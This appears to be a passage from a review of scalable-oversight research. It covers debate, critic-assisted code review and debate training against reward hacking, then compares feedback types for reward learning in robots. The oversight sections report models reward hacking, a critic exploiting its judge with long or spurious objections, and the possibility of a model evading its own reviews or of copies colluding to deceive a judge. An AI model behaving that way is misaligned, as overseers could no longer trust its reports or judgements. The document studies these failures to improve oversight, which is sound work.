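Models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people (by 6.9%) and a single adviser did not (−1.3%). In that study, however, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 judged more accurately than the people they imitated (78.5% against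 70.1%).

The debaters also have to know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clear benefits when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but mixed results when the debaters and the judge had the same information. A code reviewer usually has the same files as the model, so debate can help her only if the debaters understand those files better than she does.

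### Is the help better than simply agreeing?

A single adviser that argues for a false answer half the time is an easy method to beat, and it differs from real assistants, which people know are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore chose questions that a GPT-4 model answered correctly 75% of the time and told participants that it was right most of the time. Someone who always agrees with such a model scores 75% but catches none of its errors.

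In the first of their two studies, 192 people talked to the model about its answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

Both findings can be true. Suppose people working without the arguments accept 90% of the model's correct answers and reject 30% of its wrong ones. With the arguments, they accept 84% of the correct answers and reject 48% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy is 75% in both cases. If the model is right 95% of the time, the arguments lower overall accuracy from 87% to 82%, although people still catch more of its errors. Whether people supervise better with or without the arguments depends on how much harm a missed error does, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision.

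In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching the internet, and the model guided half of them in doing so. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Some of that success probably came from participants who answered the questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This kind of supervision gets weaker as models improve, because there are fewer questions where the person knows something the model doesn't.

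### Training against an opponent

These experiments measure whether help improves judgements, but not whether training on those judgements produces a better model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the latter at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a model as the judge. They chose maths problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of training and used them only to measure accuracy.

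A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved a problem in the role of Alice, then criticised that solution in the role of Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The baseline had no Bob, so the judge saw only the solution.

Baseline accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward continued to rise, the same reward-hacking pattern seen in the Atari games. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more training steps. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

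Debate alone did not prevent reward hacking. In early experiments, Bob, the critic, learned to write ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but also kept Bob from fully explaining complicated errors. The researchers think that without such limits, a critic will probably learn to exploit its judge by default. They describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

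### What help adds, and what it cannot check

Critics, splitting and debate all change what a person sees before she judges. Her answer is still a comparison or a rating, so engineers can train on it as before. This help is most valuable for work whose faults are hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points them out, such as the /safedir function. It helps less when the objection is as hard to judge as the work itself.

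An assistant also helps a reviewer less when both miss the same things. If each misses 20% of bugs, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same bugs. In Codex, the same model writes and reviews code, so its reviews may well miss the same problems it missed while writing. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to evade its own checks, but say there is no clean, direct way to measure this. So far, the model's reviews have been about as effective on Codex's code as on code written by people, though their effectiveness fell faster on Codex's code when the model had less computing time.

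One partial check is to plant bugs and count how many get past both the reviewer and her critic. But McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differ considerably from those a model makes by itself, and they may differ even more from faults that a model hides on purpose.

There is also no good evidence that help for reviewers can keep pace with the systems they check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested four oversight games. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate was the most successful of the four, but success declined in all of them as the supervised system grew stronger. The 2025 study also assumes that both debaters really argue against each other, which would be false if two copies of a model cooperated to deceive the judge.

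*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer comes close, but it mainly helps developers decide what to change, and Trębacz and colleagues don't report training a model on the judgements of people who used it. McAleese and colleagues describe the missing experiment, which they considered too expensive: train one model on labels from people assisted by a critic and another on labels from people without one, then compare the code the two models write.

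## The same tasks taught with different kinds of feedback

Most of the cases so far differ in too many ways to show which kind of human input a system learns more from. A smaller group of studies keeps the task fixed and varies the kind of feedback. Researchers need a single model of how people give feedback before they can compare a demonstration with a button press.

### One formula for every kind of input

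Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person doesn't think of it as choosing. Someone who stops a robot, for instance, has chosen a halted robot over one that carries on. In this model, the probability that she chooses option c from the set C is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

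where r(c) is the return of the behaviour that the option stands for. The *rationality coefficient* β (unrelated to the βs in earlier formulas) describes how reliably she picks good options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes ever more likely to choose the best option.

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid of two rows and three columns, from the top left square to the top right. There is a puddle in the top middle square. If the robot may not visit a square twice, it has four routes:

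| Route | Steps | Puddles | Return if a step costs 1 and the puddle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Along the bottom row | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Two zigzags, which use both rows and still cross the puddle | 4 | 1 | −7 each |

In a comparison, the set has two options. A person with β = 1 who compares the straight route with the bottom row prefers the bottom row with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 73%, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. In a demonstration, the set contains every route, so she takes the bottom row with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + 2e⁻⁷) = 68%.

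Corrections and stops fit the same formula. A correction is a choice between the robot's route and an improved one, and a stop is a choice between letting the robot continue and having it stay where it is.

### What each answer rules out

The robot isn't told in advance the penalty a for each step or the penalty b for the puddle. A negative penalty would mean that the person likes longer routes or likes the robot to drive through the puddle. If she never makes mistakes, her preference for the bottom row over the straight route means that −4a ≥ −2a − b, or b ≥ 2a. Half of all possible pairs (a, b) satisfy this.

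If she demonstrates the bottom row, the robot also learns that this row is at least as good as the zigzags, so b ≥ 0. Together, the two conditions leave 32% of the possible pairs, so one demonstration teaches the robot more than a single comparison does.

More demonstrations from the same corner add no information, because she always takes the best route. But a second comparison can be between two bad routes. If she prefers the straight route to a zigzag, then −2a − b ≥ −4a − b, so a ≥ 0. The two comparisons leave only 7% of the pairs.

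Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result. With unlimited answers, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or stops do, because each of these is a restricted comparison. A demonstration ranks the best run above others from the same start, and a correction ranks two runs from the same start. A stop ranks a halted run above its own continuation, so it gives information only about what occurs in that run.

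The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The teacher can compare any two runs, even from different starting points.
- She never answers wrongly, which means that β is infinite.
- The reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows, such as steps and puddles.
- Some comparison adds information that the other kind of feedback can't supply.

The puddle grid shows how the last assumption can fail. If the person is also allowed to start a demonstration in the puddle, she will step straight to the goal instead of taking three steps around. That choice shows that a ≥ 0, so demonstrations leave the same 7% as comparisons. The first assumption is harder to meet with real people, who struggle to compare runs that have little in common.

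Most teachers can give only a limited number of answers, and demonstrations do better than comparisons when answers are scarce. A comparison yields one inequality, while a demonstration yields one for every other action the person could have taken at each step. Ten steps with four possible actions each therefore yield up to 30 inequalities, though many overlap.

Larian and colleagues measured the effect on a small grid, using between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards at every amount of feedback, and the first demonstration accounted for most of the narrowing. With 15 to 20 answers, comparisons left a set nearly as small. The sets left by corrections and stops soon levelled off at a much larger size.

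### Preferences that one building cannot reveal

As with the parcel robot, it may not be possible to learn everything a person wants from a single building. If the building has no puddles, b stays unknown no matter how many comparisons the person makes.

Larian and colleagues state the condition in terms of feature differences, such as "two more steps, one puddle fewer". If a second environment allows differences that no combination of those from the first can produce, some reward will fit all possible feedback from the first but contradict feedback from the second.

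Their remedy is to choose informative environments first and then informative questions within them. They tested it with a simulated expert teacher on two kinds of grid world. Each kind had 50 layouts, ten of which they kept for testing. On the test layouts, the policies lost little or no reward with any kind of feedback. Random teaching with the same number of questions did worse. On average, the method needed about 5 layouts for demonstrations, 7 for corrections or comparisons, and 9 for stops.

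With random teaching in a grid with lava, the robot also learned more from stops than from comparisons, contrary to the proof's ranking. The simulated teacher stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, which was by far the worst mistake, whereas two runs picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava. An unlimited supply of comparisons would include the useful pairs, but a small random sample often missed them.

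### Trusting people too much

The proof assumes perfect answers, but a real robot has to estimate how reliable its teacher is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often use one fixed value of β, such as 1, for every kind of feedback, even though the same person may be more reliable when comparing two clips than when using a joystick.

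In the puddle grid, suppose the robot is given that a step costs 1 and assigns equal probability to the puddle costing 3 or 1. The true cost is 3, but the person mistakenly picks the straight route instead of the one along the bottom row. The robot then assigns 73% probability to the wrong cost if it assumes β = 1, and more than 99% if it assumes β = 5. If the person had answered correctly, the robot would have favoured the right cost under either assumption, but less confidently with β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring towards a low β when no good estimate is available.

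They tested this in simulated grid worlds with demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They estimated β by asking each simulated person for feedback on rewards the robot already knew. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated β led to much better rewards than the default of 1 and worked about as well as the true value.

Estimating β also helped with some systematic errors. It improved learning from demonstrators who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of a run, but not from those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. It often still did much worse than a method given the exact bias, because β describes how much a person errs but not in which direction.

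The choice of β also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative kind when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when it was low, even though the simulated person was equally unreliable at both. A nearly random demonstrator in the puddle grid takes a zigzag about half the time, and a zigzag is weak evidence about whether she would rather get wet or walk further, so a well-chosen comparison leaves zigzags out.

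Ghosal and colleagues then asked seven people for five demonstrations and five comparisons on each of five rewards. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β was especially helpful when the software could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

The study supports using a separate β for each kind of feedback. It is not evidence that comparing is generally easier than demonstrating, because the researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by adding slippery controls.

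### Six kinds of feedback from software

Grid worlds are small enough for software to consider every plausible reward. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used neural reward models on ten larger tasks: six simulated bodies learning to move, one robot arm and three driving scenarios. Software that knew the true reward supplied six kinds of feedback:

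| Kind | What the software supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | Which of two clips earned more |
| Demonstration | A clip by an expert policy, to rank above random behaviour |
| Correction | A better clip from the same starting state |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups was better |

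Each reward model learned from about 10,000 examples of one kind of feedback, and a policy then learned from the model's predictions. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, though demonstrations gave the best results in Swimmer, where a simulated body learns to swim. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. In three tasks, some policies performed as well as the expert, but in other tasks, including Swimmer, the policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

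With 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. The theory that might favour comparisons here is about how precisely feedback determines the reward, not how well the resulting policy performs. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated only weakly with the true reward, yet the policy was nearly as good as the expert. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the policies were disappointing. A reward can misjudge mediocre behaviour and still lead to a good policy if it steers training in the right direction.

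The researchers also added errors to the feedback. Errors affected descriptions the least, and ratings and comparisons more. Moderate errors sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors mostly affected pairs of similar clips, and that the reward model therefore learned mainly from pairs with a clear difference.

Combining the six kinds of feedback had mixed results. In HalfCheetah, a running task, a policy trained on the average of the six reward models did as well as the policy trained on the best single kind. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average of the policies trained on single kinds. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen kinds work better together than all six.

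The ranking would probably change if the feedback came from real people. The simulated ratings came from a fixed scale, whereas Christiano and colleagues found that people's scores were much less consistent than their comparisons. Software produced the descriptions by sorting thousands of states and actions into groups and calculating each group's exact average reward. A person would have to understand what the states in a group had in common before judging them, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect. They also used about the same number of examples for each kind of feedback, although a person would take far longer to record 10,000 demonstrations than to give 10,000 ratings.

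### Guiding, correcting and ranking a robot arm

Someone who teaches a robot arm in person can guide it through the whole task, push it back on course when it errs, or watch several attempts and rank them. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, combine all three in one reward model:

1. For each demonstration, software creates slightly distorted copies of the motion. The model learns to score the original above the copies.
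2. For each correction, the model learns to score the person's motion above distorted copies of it, and also above the stretch of the robot's motion that it replaced.
3. For each ranking, the model learns to score the runs in the person's order.

All three steps use the Bradley-Terry loss, and training minimises the sum of the losses. The software then searches for the motion with the highest predicted reward, so the arm doesn't need to practise by trial and error next to a person.

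Fifteen simulated people each gave a simulated robot six inputs to teach it to carry a cup of coffee, either close to the table or without passing over a laptop. Two inputs of each of the three kinds produced better motions than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. The next best were corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations.

This result differs from the grid experiment by Larian and colleagues, in which corrections did much worse than demonstrations when feedback was limited. Timing may explain much of the difference. The grid experiment used a random sample of corrections. In Mehta and Losey's experiment, simulated people corrected the robot's latest attempt, and the robot learned from each correction before trying again. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations at once. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections to this step-by-step learning, so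 their result doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback.

Researchers also disagree about the order of the inputs. Mehta and Losey put demonstrations first by default and cite an earlier proof that this is optimal. Ghosal and colleagues consider this rule insufficient because the most informative first question depends on how reliable the person is.

Another set of simulations tested the assumption that the robot has all the features that matter. When no features were missing, methods that relied on known features did as well as Mehta and Losey's or better. When one or more were missing, Mehta and Losey's method usually did better. A robot whose only feature is its distance from the goal will treat every push as information about that distance, even if the person is trying to keep the cup upright. Better feedback can't solve this unless the reward model can represent what the person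 means.

Mehta and Losey also tested their method with 15 people, in three groups of five. Each group taught a real arm one task, using four learning algorithms in turn. With the combined method, people gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The robot generally learned the task better with this method than with the other three, which used different mixtures of input. But nobody used the combined method with only one kind of feedback, so the study can't show which kind taught the robot most.

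The participants found it about equally easy to give feedback to all four algorithms and showed no clear preference for using several kinds of feedback. Two of the rival algorithms let them correct part of a motion. After two demonstrations, though, the robot was still so far off that they preferred to demonstrate the whole task again, since a correction saves effort only if most of the motion is already right.

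### How much work it is

Demonstrating is tiring partly because the person has to attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep it well clear of a laptop but forget about the person standing nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore models the person with a separate β for each feature, which in this example would be high for the laptop and close to zero for the bystander.

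The robot estimates which features the demonstrator neglected, discards what it inferred about those features from the demonstrations, and learns about them from comparisons instead. In simulation, its choices after five questions were on average 13% better than those of a standard method that relies on the demonstrations for every feature.

In a study with 12 people, the method again led to better rewards. Telling people which feature to focus on improved the rewards further and made the work feel easier. Because the researchers gave the software the correct list of neglected features, the study doesn't test how well a robot can find them.

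The hint also has a drawback, because a person who considers only the bystander gives no information about how to weigh the bystander's safety against the laptop's. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with such hints peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant in the study preferred to balance the features themselves.

Merker and colleagues then compared these participants' workload with that of 12 people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm. Both groups had received hints and filled in the same standard workload questionnaire.

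| Measure | Answering comparisons | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The difference in physical demand is large, as expected when one group moved a robot arm and the other watched simulated motions. The difference in overall workload could be due to chance. With so few people, the data are compatible with comparing being anywhere from about 18 points less work to 4 points more. The study therefore gives no good reason to think comparing is mentally easier than demonstrating, but it can't rule out a worthwhile reduction in workload.

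The two groups also came from different studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to them, and some people rate any task as more tiring than others do. A study in which each person gave both kinds of feedback would remove this problem.

Effort matters for the theory too, because Larian and colleagues count one demonstration and one comparison as equal effort. In their small grid, about 15 to 20 comparisons narrowed down the reward roughly as much as one demonstration. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, 15 comparisons take one minute, so a demonstration that took several minutes to set up and record would be slower. The ratio may be very different for larger tasks, and people need longer to compare longer runs.

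None of these five studies gave the same people equal time with each kind of feedback on the same task. Ghosal and colleagues' study comes closest, because all seven participants gave both demonstrations and comparisons, but it fixed the number of inputs instead of the time. Repeating it with ordinary controls and, say, ten minutes for each kind of feedback would show how much a robot can learn from each for the same amount of human work.
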